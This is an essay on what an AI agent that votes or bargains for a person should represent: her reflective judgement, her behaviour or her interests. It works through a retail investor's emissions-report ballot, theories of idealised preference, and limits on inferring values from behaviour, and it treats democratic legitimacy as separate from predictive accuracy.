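# What an AI agent should represent: a person's reflective judgement, behaviour or interests, and which of these is democratically legitimate

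## What can it mean for an AI agent to represent a person's values?

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most agents do tasks such as booking travel or writing code. A few take part in collective decisions on a person's behalf, and researchers have proposed many more that would vote, bargain over terms, or argue a position in a discussion the person has no time to attend. An agent that speaks, votes or bargains in a person's name is an AI representative, and that person is its principal.

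One working example is Habermolt, a public platform where each user's agent learns the user's views, deliberates with other users' agents, and returns so that the user can revise what it said. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes the agent as a stand-in for an absent person who can still correct it. Other systems use AI to mediate between people who speak for themselves. *HABERMOLT*, the conference paper on the platform, calls the newer arrangement, where agents speak for people, "AI-delegated deliberation".

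The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists seven components that almost any account of representation will contain. One is the thing represented, which might be opinions, preferences, interests or needs. A human politician can leave this vague, but the builder of an AI representative has less room to do so, because they must choose data for the model to learn from and a standard to test its output against. Those choices largely determine what the AI represents.

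### Three targets

Under dispositional representation, the agent acts on what the principal would endorse after reflection under stated conditions. Under behavioural representation, the agent acts as the principal acts, or as a model based on a record of her choices predicts she would act. Under interest representation, the agent acts to benefit the principal, whether or not she would agree.

These names are not standard. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of the behavioural target called "digital representation", which means simulating a person's behaviour so that a decision procedure yields equivalent outcomes. The paper also considers a stricter standard, the digital clone, whose probability of making any given statement in any given situation equals the person's own. This test is too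 strong in one way, since an agent that words a point differently may still bring the group to the same result, and too weak in another, since small mismatches can compound over several rounds of discussion. The paper therefore counts a representative as good if replacing the person with it leaves the expected payoffs from the final outcome unchanged under every decision procedure in some class. The benchmark is still what the person would in fact say, so if she would say something foolish, a good representative in this sense says something with the same effect.

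The dispositional target appears in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which proposes AI proxies for small investors in company votes. The proxies would begin by predicting how the investors would vote. Later, they might vote as the investors would if they had much more time, knowledge and resources. The paper links this to "extrapolated volition", an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004.

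It is easy to confuse these two targets. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question on how important it is to people that an AI agent change its mind only when the person it represents would. But whether a person would change her mind depends on the conditions. She may keep her view when she skims the exchange, yet change it after an hour with the arguments. Only a behavioural agent, not a dispositional one, should copy her response when skimming.

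### An investor and a ballot

When a retail investor holds shares through a mutual fund, the fund's managers ordinarily vote those shares. Some large managers let investors choose from a menu of ready-made voting policies, but few do. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors opted into Vanguard's pilot. Suppose one such investor instead has an AI representative, which must vote on a proposal for a company to report its emissions. The company's management recommends voting against it.

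She has voted with management in the past, but if she spent an afternoon reading the case for and against the proposal, she would support it. An adviser who knows her finances judges that opposing it would be best for her savings.

The behavioural and interest agents vote against the report, and the dispositional agent votes for it. The first two agree only by coincidence. If management changed its mind and recommended the report, the behavioural agent would vote for it, because that is what her record predicts, while the interest agent would still vote against it, because nothing about her savings would have changed. No two of the targets are interchangeable, even though at least two of the three agents must agree on any ballot with only two options.

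The principal's expressed preference, meaning what she says she wants when asked, is separate from all of these. Suppose that when she signed up she told the agent, "Just vote with the board." This fits her record, but she could have said it before ever casting a vote. She might change her mind after an afternoon's reading, or she may have meant only that she did not want to hear about routine appointments. A behavioural agent treats the remark as one more piece of data, a dispositional agent treats it as evidence, possibly poor evidence, of what she would endorse, and an interest agent can override it.

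Researchers nonetheless most readily use expressed preferences as the standard. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses digital twins, models built from data about one person to reproduce what that person would say or choose, and observes that developers can evaluate a personal twin against the preferences its subject expresses. This test is convenient because developers can simply ask the person, but a twin could pass it and still disagree with what the person would say after reflection.

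A person can also use an instruction to choose the target of representation. "Vote the way I would if I'd read the thing" is a request for dispositional representation, while "Do whatever is best for my savings" is a request for interest representation. An agent that then votes against the report is doing as she asked. This makes the charge of paternalism much weaker, because paternalism means substituting one's own judgement for a competent person's, for her good and without her consent.

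The method of counting votes does not determine what an agent should represent. In the scheme that Fulay and colleagues sketch, each investor i has a weight vᵢ equal to her share of the money in the fund. A model estimates πᵢ, the probability that she supports a particular proposal given what it knows about her preferences, and the fund adds up vᵢπᵢ over all its investors. The sum works equally well whether "supports" means that she would vote for the proposal today or that she would vote for it after studying the question. Checking the model requires a choice between these meanings. Fulay and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with investors' real votes on existing proposals. This tests behavioural fidelity, where fidelity is how closely an agent's output matches the target it is supposed to represent.

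### Gabriel's list

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, have a longer list of options. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with, mainly for the case of one person and one agent. Applied to the investor, they are as follows.

| Gabriel's option | What the agent does | Vote on the report | Nearest target |
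|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Against | None: expressed preference |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Unclear: she may have had only routine votes in mind | None: expressed preference |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour reveals she prefers | Against | Behavioural |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | For | Dispositional |
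| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Against, if savings settle it | Interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Depends on whose values | No single one |

The fit is decent but not exact. For example, an agent that follows revealed preferences infers what a person is trying to achieve from what she does, whereas the agents of Jarrett and colleagues only have to reproduce the effect of what she does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the AI literature often confuses Gabriel's options, and connects them to particular techniques. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed choices, belongs with revealed preferences. Methods that try to subtract a person's cognitive biases from the same sort of data come closer to informed preferences. The same voting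 record could therefore be used to build either a behavioural agent or a dispositional one, depending on how much of it the designer attributes to error.

Informed preferences, which Gabriel's abstract calls "ideal preferences", are a fairly thin version of the dispositional target. On his account, they are what a person would want if she had the relevant information and were instrumentally rational, meaning that she chose effective means to her ends. He points out, alluding to Hume, that such a person could still want to harm herself or others. Other accounts of reflection might add time, calm or consistency. Any such set of conditions is called an idealisation, and the investor's vote could depend on which one the designer picks.

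In Gabriel's account, the usual theories of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy and relationships as well as material goods, so an adviser who looks only at the investor's savings has judged only part of her interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the literature on political representation has no agreed, workable account of interests, which has led political scientists to study expressed preferences instead.

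Gabriel favours values because an agent that follows moral principles can take some direction from its principal while respecting limits on what it may do to other people. It can also take account of things, such as the natural world, that matter apart from anyone's preferences or welfare. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition is hard to operationalise and proposes a narrower one, in which values are the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely instrumental. If one of the investor's criteria is that companies should be open about the damage they do, an agent could apply it to a ballot she has never seen. Values defined this way are close to the dispositional target.

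*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things but are not the right target for alignment themselves. On this view, her habit of voting with management might show that she trusts the board's expertise, or only that she has never had time to read the papers. These explanations would support different votes on the emissions report.

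### Delegates and trustees

Political theory has an older pair of terms for a similar choice. A delegate follows the expressed wishes of constituents, while a trustee acts on their own judgement of what is best, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol he would. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still frames the debate, thought both sides were partly right. Recent work on AI representatives shows why these terms don't quite fit AI agents, even if we treat a behavioural agent as a delegate, an interest agent as a trustee, and a dispositional agent as somewhere in between.

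Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models vote on policies for a hundred invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how a voter with a given profile would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how a "yes" and a "no" would affect that voter's welfare in the short and the long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. They describe the delegate as mirroring expressed preferences, but the model predicted behaviour, which can differ from those preferences. They also tie the trustee both to a person's best interest and to the values she would hold if better informed. These two conflict in the investor's ballot, because her savings give her a reason to vote against the report, but on reflection she would support it.

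The labels had a large effect on the simulated votes. Average support for increasing immigration into the United States was 59% when the models acted as delegates and 92% when they acted as trustees who gave most weight to the long term. But the models favoured immigration by default, so part of that gap may come from their own opinions rather than the voters' interests.

Other writers draw these distinctions differently. The shareholder proposal calls its AI representatives delegates, although the hope is that they will one day vote as a better-informed investor would, which could mean going against the investor's expressed wishes. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, describes an agent that ideally represents your values, goals and intentions, and calls it "a delegate" that keeps other agents acting in your best interest.

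Andrew Rehfeld, a political theorist whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that the distinction between trustee and delegate conflates whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions such as losing an election. Even Burke's trustee and the interest agent differ, because the trustee aimed at the good of the whole nation and the interest agent aims at the good of one investor. The dispositional agent relies on the investor's judgement, as a delegate does, but it is a judgement she has not yet made, so the agent may set aside what she now says, as a trustee might.

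### Legitimacy

So far the question has concerned one person and her agent, but other people also have to live with the result of a vote. A collective decision is democratically legitimate if the way it was made gives it the authority to bind people, including those who disagree with it.

Predicting a person's votes accurately is different from being authorised to cast them. People authorise a representative by giving it, beforehand, the power to vote for them, which they can later take back. A pollster who could predict every ballot in a country without error would still not have held an election, because nobody gave the pollster that power. A senator who badly misreads her state, however, still casts a valid vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in Pitkin's "formalistic" view of representation, the rules for authorising representatives and holding them to account contain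 no standard for how well they do the job. An AI representative may need to be highly accurate before its votes can be legitimate, but showing this would take an argument, since accuracy and legitimacy are not the same by definition.

Good outcomes do not make a decision legitimate either. If a clerk forged ballots to get the emissions report through, the vote would bind nobody, even if the report benefited every shareholder. Gabriel similarly argues that, for AI in general, the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to discover the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) extends this to assistants that act on a user's behalf. An assistant can go wrong by favouring its user too much over society, and what counts as too much depends on principles that have public support.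 An investor's complete satisfaction with her agent is therefore not enough to show that other people should accept its vote.

Her case is also an imperfect model of a democratic one, because voting power in the fund grows with the money invested, whereas citizens in an election have one vote each. It is therefore more useful for seeing how the targets differ than for deciding what citizens owe to each other's agents.

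On one view, only dispositional representation can make an AI representative's acts democratically legitimate. Behavioural and interest representation fail, on this view, because nobody can verify that the agent is doing what it should, or because the agent replaces the principal's judgement with another's.

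## What is it that a person would endorse on reflection?

The investor has never studied the emissions report, but a dispositional agent votes for it because she would support it if she had. This assumes there is already a fact about what she would support. If there is, it is a fact about her dispositions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, she may be disposed to support the report even if she never studies it.

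She has many dispositions, however, and a designer who picks the wrong one will build a behavioural agent under another name.

### Acting and endorsing

One influential account defines what people want by how they are disposed to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), people desire something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. An agent built on this account would infer the investor's desires and beliefs from her votes, then use them to predict her next vote. It could handle ballots on subjects she has never voted on, but it would still be a behavioural agent, because if she is disposed to tick management's box without reading, it will tick that box too.

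A person's disposition to endorse an act concerns how she would judge it, which can differ from what she is disposed to do. For example, she can be disposed to vote against a report tonight and also disposed to wish she hadn't after an afternoon's reading.

The gap between a person's judgement and her behaviour is widest when she is unwell. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people who see the good they could do but, through illness, apathy or despair, lack the will to do it. Smith concludes that someone who judges an act desirable has some motive to do it unless she is irrational, so judging and wanting go together only when nothing like illness or despair interferes. An accurate behavioural agent for a severely depressed citizen might leave her ballot blank, while a dispositional agent would cast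 the vote she thinks worth casting.

Some desires may also have no matching disposition to act. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues that people can want things that they can do nothing to bring about. The investor might wish that the company had never opened its coal mines. She can't change that, but the wish could still affect her verdict on the emissions report.

Endorsing is also something people do, usually by saying so, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count speech as action when they describe this family of theories. A disposition to say "yes, vote for it" is then also a disposition to act. It differs from ordinary behaviour because the afternoon's reading comes first. Without the reading, the agent is only predicting how she would answer a survey question, which a behavioural agent could do.

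Under the dispositional target, then, an act represents a person P if P would endorse its being done in P's name after going through a process R, which sets out the idealisation as a procedure. Wanting the outcome is not enough, because the investor might hope the report passes and still object to an agent voting for it on her behalf, perhaps because she works for the company. Whether an endorsement that P never gave could bind anyone, as real consent can, is a separate question about legitimacy.

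This resembles Lewis's general account of value in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), an essay from the same 1989 symposium. On his account, something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Most of these questions are easy to answer for an AI representative. Valuing is endorsing, the things valued are acts in someone's name, and "we" is one person.

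The question about necessity matters in practice. Lewis denies that his theory makes different things valuable whenever people have different dispositions, but he admits that "it comes too close for comfort". An AI representative's target does depend on the person's dispositions, so if years of using the agent change what the investor would endorse, the target changes too. Most of the disagreement, however, is about the ideal conditions.

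### What goes into R

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt answers with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls relevant information to mind when it bears on her desires, without being swayed by anybody's prestige or by rewards and punishments. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational, however odd they are. Suppose the investor trusts boards because her father used to laugh at shareholders who questioned them. If she kept reminding herself how often boards had been wrong about pollution, her trust might fade or it might not, and Brandt would accept either result.

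Brandt restricts the information to what is available in the person's own day, so an agent could at least try to simulate the procedure. Peter Railton (1986) sets no such limit. He identifies a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning about means and ends. Railton's idealised investor would know the company's true emissions, but her agent does not, so it would have to guess how she would react to facts it lacks.

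Brandt and Railton were both asking what is good for a person, so their theories also bear on interest representation. But the investor might endorse the report for the sake of people who live near the company's plants, knowing it would cost her money. An agent can use Brandt's or Railton's conditions to find out what she would endorse without assuming that whatever she endorses is good for her.

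Lewis relies more on imagination. As Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), Lewis thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions for valuing it are those of imaginative acquaintance with it. An addict who wishes she didn't crave a drug desires it without valuing it. The investor would have to vividly imagine owning a company that publishes its emissions and owning one that keeps them secret, and then notice which she wants to want. Reading about the companies would not be enough. Nolan also points out that the "we" in Lewis's theory can, in the limiting case, be a single speaker, so the theory can be applied to one principal at a time.

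Smith's account is the most demanding. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the idealised person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires coherent. She may drop some desires and acquire others because the new set makes better sense. Smith also argued that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that fully rational people would converge on what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, agents that carried out his R perfectly for every investor in a fund would disagree only where the investors' circumstances differed, so there would be much less point in giving each investor her own agent.

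These four accounts can give different answers. If the investor's trust in boards survives Brandt's procedure, she votes against the report. Smith's demand for coherence might remove that trust, because that trust conflicts with her general suspicion of people who assess their own work. A developer who advertises an agent that votes "as you would on reflection" therefore needs to say which account the agent follows before users can tell how it will vote.

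### Copying the reflective self or taking her advice

Even with R settled, a person could either do what their fully rational self would do or follow that self's advice. Smith illustrated the difference with a case adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player who has just lost badly wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of him would be calm and would walk across the court to shake hands. If the angry man copies this, he will come within reach of his opponent and hit him. The rational version, knowing this, would advise him to leave the court.

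Copying also fails for the investor. If she had spent an afternoon reading the papers, she would not need an agent and would simply vote. She might also go to the annual meeting to question the directors about their figures, which the actual investor could not do because she wouldn't know what to ask. An agent that copied the informed investor might therefore do nothing, or something useless. An agent that took the informed investor's advice would vote for the report.

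The general form above uses advice, because it asks whether P would endorse an act done for her as she now is. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a paper about systems that help users live by their own values, also uses advice. Its AI adviser reports what it thinks the user would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be.

Relying on advice also has a weakness, because the adviser has to care about the person she advises. A fully informed version of the investor might find the actual investor's worries trivial, as adults sometimes do with the worries they had as teenagers. Her recommendations would then be well informed, but it would not be obvious that she had the standing to make them.

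### Is there one reflective self?

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995), writing in *Ethics*, doubted that any single standpoint could contain full information. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one, and some experiences rule out others. Someone who has lived in a large city can no longer find out what it is like to know only life in a remote religious community. She could read about it, but reading would not give her the vividness that Railton requires. She could perhaps try each life in turn, forgetting the last one before she began the next, and then recover all the memories together. But it is unclear why her reaction to having all those memories at once should carry any authority.

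Rosati adds that people take in information through a particular personality and outlook, and no personality is neutral. How the informed self interprets the facts therefore depends on the personality she has when she learns them.

The objection can be answered well for the emissions report. The investor isn't choosing a life, so she only needs to know roughly what the report would cost, who would use it, and what happened at companies that published one. A single person can hold all of that in mind. But this reply works only if R is modest, and somebody has to decide where R stops. The objection is harder to answer for ballots on issues such as immigration or assisted dying, where a voter may need to understand what it is like to be someone very different.

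*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, raises a related objection against behavioural economists who find that people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details, classify this as error, and try to recover the preferences people would have without it. The paper argues that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It imagines a man with superhuman powers of reasoning and self-control in a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food they see first. Even he might want the cake only when it is at the front, because reasoning without mistakes does not guarantee a preference between cake and fruit that is independent of how they are displayed.

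This is a strong objection to any agent that claims to uncover a hidden preference by subtracting errors from a voting record. It is weaker against the general form, on which the investor would form a view of the report if she went through R, even if she doesn't have one now. That can be true even if, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues, people construct their preferences out of values and reasons as they go along. But she would have to form the same view each time she went through R, and she might not.

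### Why idealise?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks the more basic question of why we should prefer judgements made under good conditions. Usually the reason is that those conditions make a judgement more likely to be correct. There is a fact about who ran out of the bank, and a witness with a clear view and good light is more likely to get it right, so a court asks about both. Enoch argues that this reason isn't available to someone who thinks that values depend on people's responses. If there is no independent fact for the investor to get right, it is hard to see why her response after an afternoon's reading should count for more than her response now.

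Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* shows why the challenge is serious. On the view he calls idealising subjectivism, a person's idealised attitudes make something valuable, relative to her. The view denies that idealisation helps her recognise a value that already existed, even if every idealised person would agree about it. Its defenders therefore cannot justify good conditions in the way the court does.

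One reply is to compare values with colours. Whether a coat is red may depend on how it looks to people, but we don't think it changes colour under a street lamp, because we take its colour to be how it looks in ordinary daylight. Another reply is that desires are about things as they really are. If the investor opposes the report because she thinks it would cost fifty million dollars, and it would actually cost fifty thousand, then in a sense she never opposed this report. Correcting the figure serves her own concern about cost better than she could while she was mistaken.

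The second reply seems right, but it supports little more than correcting her false beliefs. It gives no reason to make her calmer or more coherent. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his response to Sobel's reply, Enoch observes that philosophers who ground norms in our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. They need to defend each of these choices separately.

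Idealising may be easier to justify for an AI representative than for a theory of value. If the investor tells her agent to vote as she would if she had read the papers, the agent has a reason to idealise, whatever the metaphysics of value turns out to be, because she asked it to. Her request also limits R, since it includes reading the papers but not developing a more coherent personality. But if she gives no such instruction, the developer has to choose R and answer Enoch's question.

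### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose the investor is undecided and reads two essays calmly and carefully. One argues that a company's owners have a right to know what damage it does. The other argues that emissions reports are expensive, rest on unreliable estimates, and change nothing.

If she reads the essay on rights first, she comes to think the ballot is about what a company owes its owners. The essay on costs then looks like a case for better measurement, and she ends up supporting the report. If she reads the essay on costs first, she comes to think the ballot is about spending the owners' money on paperwork. The essay on rights then looks like a case for a law that covers every company, and she ends up opposing this one company's report. Her conclusion is path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which she reads the essays, even though she has the same information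 and the same amount of time in both cases.

For example, suppose her support is measured on a scale from −10 to 10, and she votes for the report if her score is positive. Each essay moves her 6 points towards its side, or only 3 if she already leans at least 4 points the other way. If she starts at 0 and reads the essay on rights first, she moves to 6, and the essay on costs then moves her back to 3. In the opposite order she moves to −6 and then to −3, so she votes against the report.

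More time to reflect, which is one of the most common parts of R, makes this worse. If she keeps rereading both essays in the same order, her score after each full round goes from 3 to 6 to 7 and stays there. In the opposite order it settles at −7, so the extra time makes two versions of the same person more confident in opposite conclusions.

Whether the reading order matters also depends on where she starts. If she began at 4, she would finish at 7 in either order. If she began at 2, she would finish at 5 in one order and −1 in the other. These numbers are invented, and how often real people behave like this is an empirical question. But in this model the order affects people with weak starting views, and a retail investor probably has weak views on most of the proposals that reach her.

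The investor gives less weight to whichever essay she reads second. This isn't obviously a bias, because she is using what she learned from the first essay to judge the second, and that is a large part of reflection. A designer who considers it a bias could write an R that rules it out, so that each essay always moves her 6 points. Order would then no longer matter, but she would finish where she began, and if she began at 0, the agent would have no vote to cast.

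Her agent could always present the essays in a fixed order, but then whoever chose the order would decide the votes of everyone without firm views, and the company's management would have a strong reason to lobby for its essay to come first. A random order would stop the lobbying, but chance would then decide her vote, and her agent would still present it as her considered judgement.

The most defensible policy is for the agent to simulate many orders and vote only when nearly all of them lead to the same result. Otherwise it should tell her that her answer depends on how she approaches the question, and let her decide. If she doesn't reply in time, it should abstain or follow a default she chose beforehand. This reduces participation somewhat, and participation was the reason for having the agent. But in such a case there is no single answer she would endorse on reflection, so a vote by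 the agent would not represent her reflective judgement.

The voting scheme that Fulay and colleagues sketch would hide this problem, because it records only the probability that each investor would support a proposal. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model has too little data about her. It could also mean that the model has plenty of data, and that she would support the proposal after half of the possible orders and oppose it after the others. More data would help only in the first case, but the sum treats both cases the same way. An agent would have to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

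### Extrapolating humanity, and extrapolating shareholders

The best-known AI proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky argued that a vastly powerful AI should aim for what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

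In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In the relevant sense, he wants box B, and few people would object to an agent that gave it to him. Yudkowsky recognised that most cases are harder, and he named several ways an extrapolation of someone's wishes can go wrong. It has a large "spread" if it could have many different results, it is a "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, and it has a large "distance" if the person would find the result hard to understand or accept.

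The investor with two essays is a case of spread. Yudkowsky's remedy for disagreement between people is to act only where their wishes cohere, which is close to the policy suggested above for disagreement between different versions of one person. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one. For an AI representative, that would mean abstaining when in doubt.

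In other respects, coherent extrapolated volition is a poor model for an AI representative. It combines everyone's wishes inside the extrapolation, which leaves nothing for a vote to settle. AI representatives would extrapolate each person separately and leave any remaining disagreement to a vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish it to, which seems to leave the choice of R to them. But the investor's opinion about how best to reflect could itself depend on which argument about reflection she heard first.

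The shareholder proposal is much less ambitious. Fulay and colleagues list several criteria for a good system of shareholder representation, and they separate fidelity to investors' preferences from "preference quality". A system has preference quality if it elicits the preferences shareholders would have after learning about a proposal and thinking it through for a reasonable time. Pass-through voting, where investors direct the votes attached to their own shares, can score well on fidelity and badly on quality, because it follows an investor's instructions even if she decided in a rush.

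Fulay and colleagues also note that an investor might reach one decision after studying an issue alone and another after discussing it with other shareholders. R must therefore specify whom the person talks to, as well as how much time and information they have. For example, an investor who reads about flood risk may be unmoved until she meets another shareholder whose house has flooded. Some reformers have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly selected investors to hold such discussions. Fulay and colleagues say it is an open question whether language models could simulate what happens in these groups.

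Nobody has yet shown that an agent can predict what investors would decide after reflection. Comparing an agent's predictions with ordinary votes can't show this, because most voters haven't reflected. A better test would resemble a deliberative poll. Researchers would give a random sample of investors time, briefing papers and access to experts, then compare their final votes with predictions made before they started. Developers would learn how well the agent predicts votes after that particular process, but not whether it was the right process to use.

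Fulay and colleagues see modelling extrapolated preferences without imposing a single "correct" one as a key challenge. They suggest that the AI could present possible future selves, or conclusions the investor might reach, for her to consider and validate. She could then ratify a prediction by actually approving it, instead of having to take it on trust. But presenting a conclusion also argues for it, and this may be the first argument she hears. An agent that opens with "after reading the papers, you would support this" has already chosen the order in which she hears the arguments. When the simulations disagree, it should show her at least one way of reaching each answer.

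### The present self and the aspirational self

Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" adds a person's aspirations for herself to R, beyond information and time. A person can learn all the facts about meat and still not be the vegetarian she hopes to become. Her hopes can also change, so a personalised AI must decide when to keep its picture of a user's values and aspirations and when to let her revise it. Lang calls this the anchoring problem. The AI can "drop anchor" by holding on to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever values or aspirations she has at the moment.

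His proposed adviser has one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and it gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a host has offered her. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The model may have been wrong about her from the start, her values may have changed, or the model may be accurate and she is denying it because she is tempted by the meal.

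Lang thinks it is fairly easy to tell whether a user never held a value or no longer holds it, if she is honest and knows herself well, because she will say which. It is harder to tell when she is making an excuse for not acting on the value, because the excuse sounds like one of the other two cases. Someone who decides that utilitarianism asks too much of her may have found a real flaw in the theory, or she may be excusing herself from giving money away. An adviser that always held her to her earlier values would treat every change of mind as weakness, while one that always followed her latest values would accept every excuse.

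Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser must each give reasons. If the user announces a sudden, large and unexplained change in her values, the adviser asks for more justification than it would for a small one. She has to defend the claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. By default the adviser supports the outlook she has endorsed after deliberation, but it doesn't treat this as final, because what looks like a passing temptation may be the start of a better view. If the evidence is unclear, it doesn't change its models until it learns more. Lang says this leaves the decision with the user, which is his answer to Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised model is meant to predict what a person must decide for herself.

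He concedes that an adviser might also instil the values it claims to find. People tend to defer to machines more than they should, so a user who is told she is an environmentalist at heart may become one because the adviser said so. The user also can't set all the rules. If she could personalise the adviser's theory of how values change, the adviser might have to use that theory to approve a revision to it that would remove the theory's authority to approve anything, including the revision. Some part of R therefore has to come from the designer, even in a system built to follow the user's values.

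Co-reasoning suits an adviser better than it suits an AI representative. Lang's user is present for the argument and makes the final choice after it. The investor hired an agent because she has no time for the argument, and the company's ballot closes on a fixed date. Suppose she told her agent two years ago that she wanted to become a more environmentally responsible investor, and has since voted with management every time. The agent can't tell whether she has given up the aspiration or merely neglected it. It could ask her when she signs up, and again every year, whether to vote according to her habits or her aspirations when they conflict. Her answer might be a poor guide to what she would say after long reflection, but she would at least have made that choice herself.

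## Can an agent learn what a person values from what the person does?

When an agent has to choose between the investor's habits and her aspirations, it can consult her past votes without taking any more of her time. Economists have long used people's choices as evidence of what they prefer. Under Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a person who takes one thing when she could have had another prefers the thing she took. But the theory assumes that she chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it.

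Inverse reinforcement learning turns revealed preference into an algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. The inverse method infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. To do this, it needs an assumption about how her actions depend on what she wants. One common assumption is that she is "noisily rational", meaning that the probability that she chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of its value to her. She therefore sometimes makes mistakes, but the worse a mistake is, the less likely she is to make it.

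Suppose a woman at a cafeteria chooses cake nine days out of ten and fruit on the tenth. If she is noisily rational, the odds of 9 to 1 mean that she values cake more than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. But if she is on a diet and gives in to temptation nine days out of ten, the algorithm still returns 2.2. It allows for random slips, but hers all favour cake, so each time she gives in, the algorithm assigns a higher probability to her valuing cake more.

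### Three explanations of one record

Some researchers have dealt with this by writing particular biases into the algorithm, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an algorithm could infer a person's biases as well as her goals. They describe a person as a goal G and a decision rule D, which includes all her reasoning, biases and errors. Applying D to G produces her behaviour B, so D(G) = B. The algorithm must infer both D and G from B.

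Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some decision rule would lead a person with that goal to behave that way. The proof is simply to pick the rule that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. If the woman in the cafeteria always takes cake, at least three pairs of goal and decision rule fit her record perfectly.

| Her goal | Her decision rule | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
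| To have cake | Choose whatever serves her goal best | Cake |
| To avoid cake | Choose whatever serves her goal worst | Cake |
| None: she doesn't care | Take cake, whatever her goal is | Cake |

Watching more lunches would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and the three pairs still fit. This is worse than a more familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where several goals would lead to the same action in one setting, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational person in other settings.

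An agent that buys her lunch could therefore do badly. Suppose each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If the agent buys cake but she hates cake and loves fruit, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. Buying fruit risks the same loss if her tastes are reversed. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind. If an agent knows nothing about the goal, then whatever it does, there is some goal for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

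When many hypotheses fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a goal and rule by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Once a programmer has a description of the woman's behaviour, each of the three pairs in the table takes only a few more lines of code. A more believable pair is that she likes cake, cares more about her health, and gives in when she can see the cake. Describing this pair takes a longer program, because it has to include how strong the temptation is, how quickly it fades, and whether it is stronger for chocolate than for lemon. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three less believable pairs.

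Simplicity can't separate the believable pair from its mirror image either. A person with exactly the opposite goal, who perversely acts as if she had the original one, behaves in the same way, and a programmer can describe her by adding two minus signs. These arguments depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable pairs are complex, and give supporting reasons but no proof.

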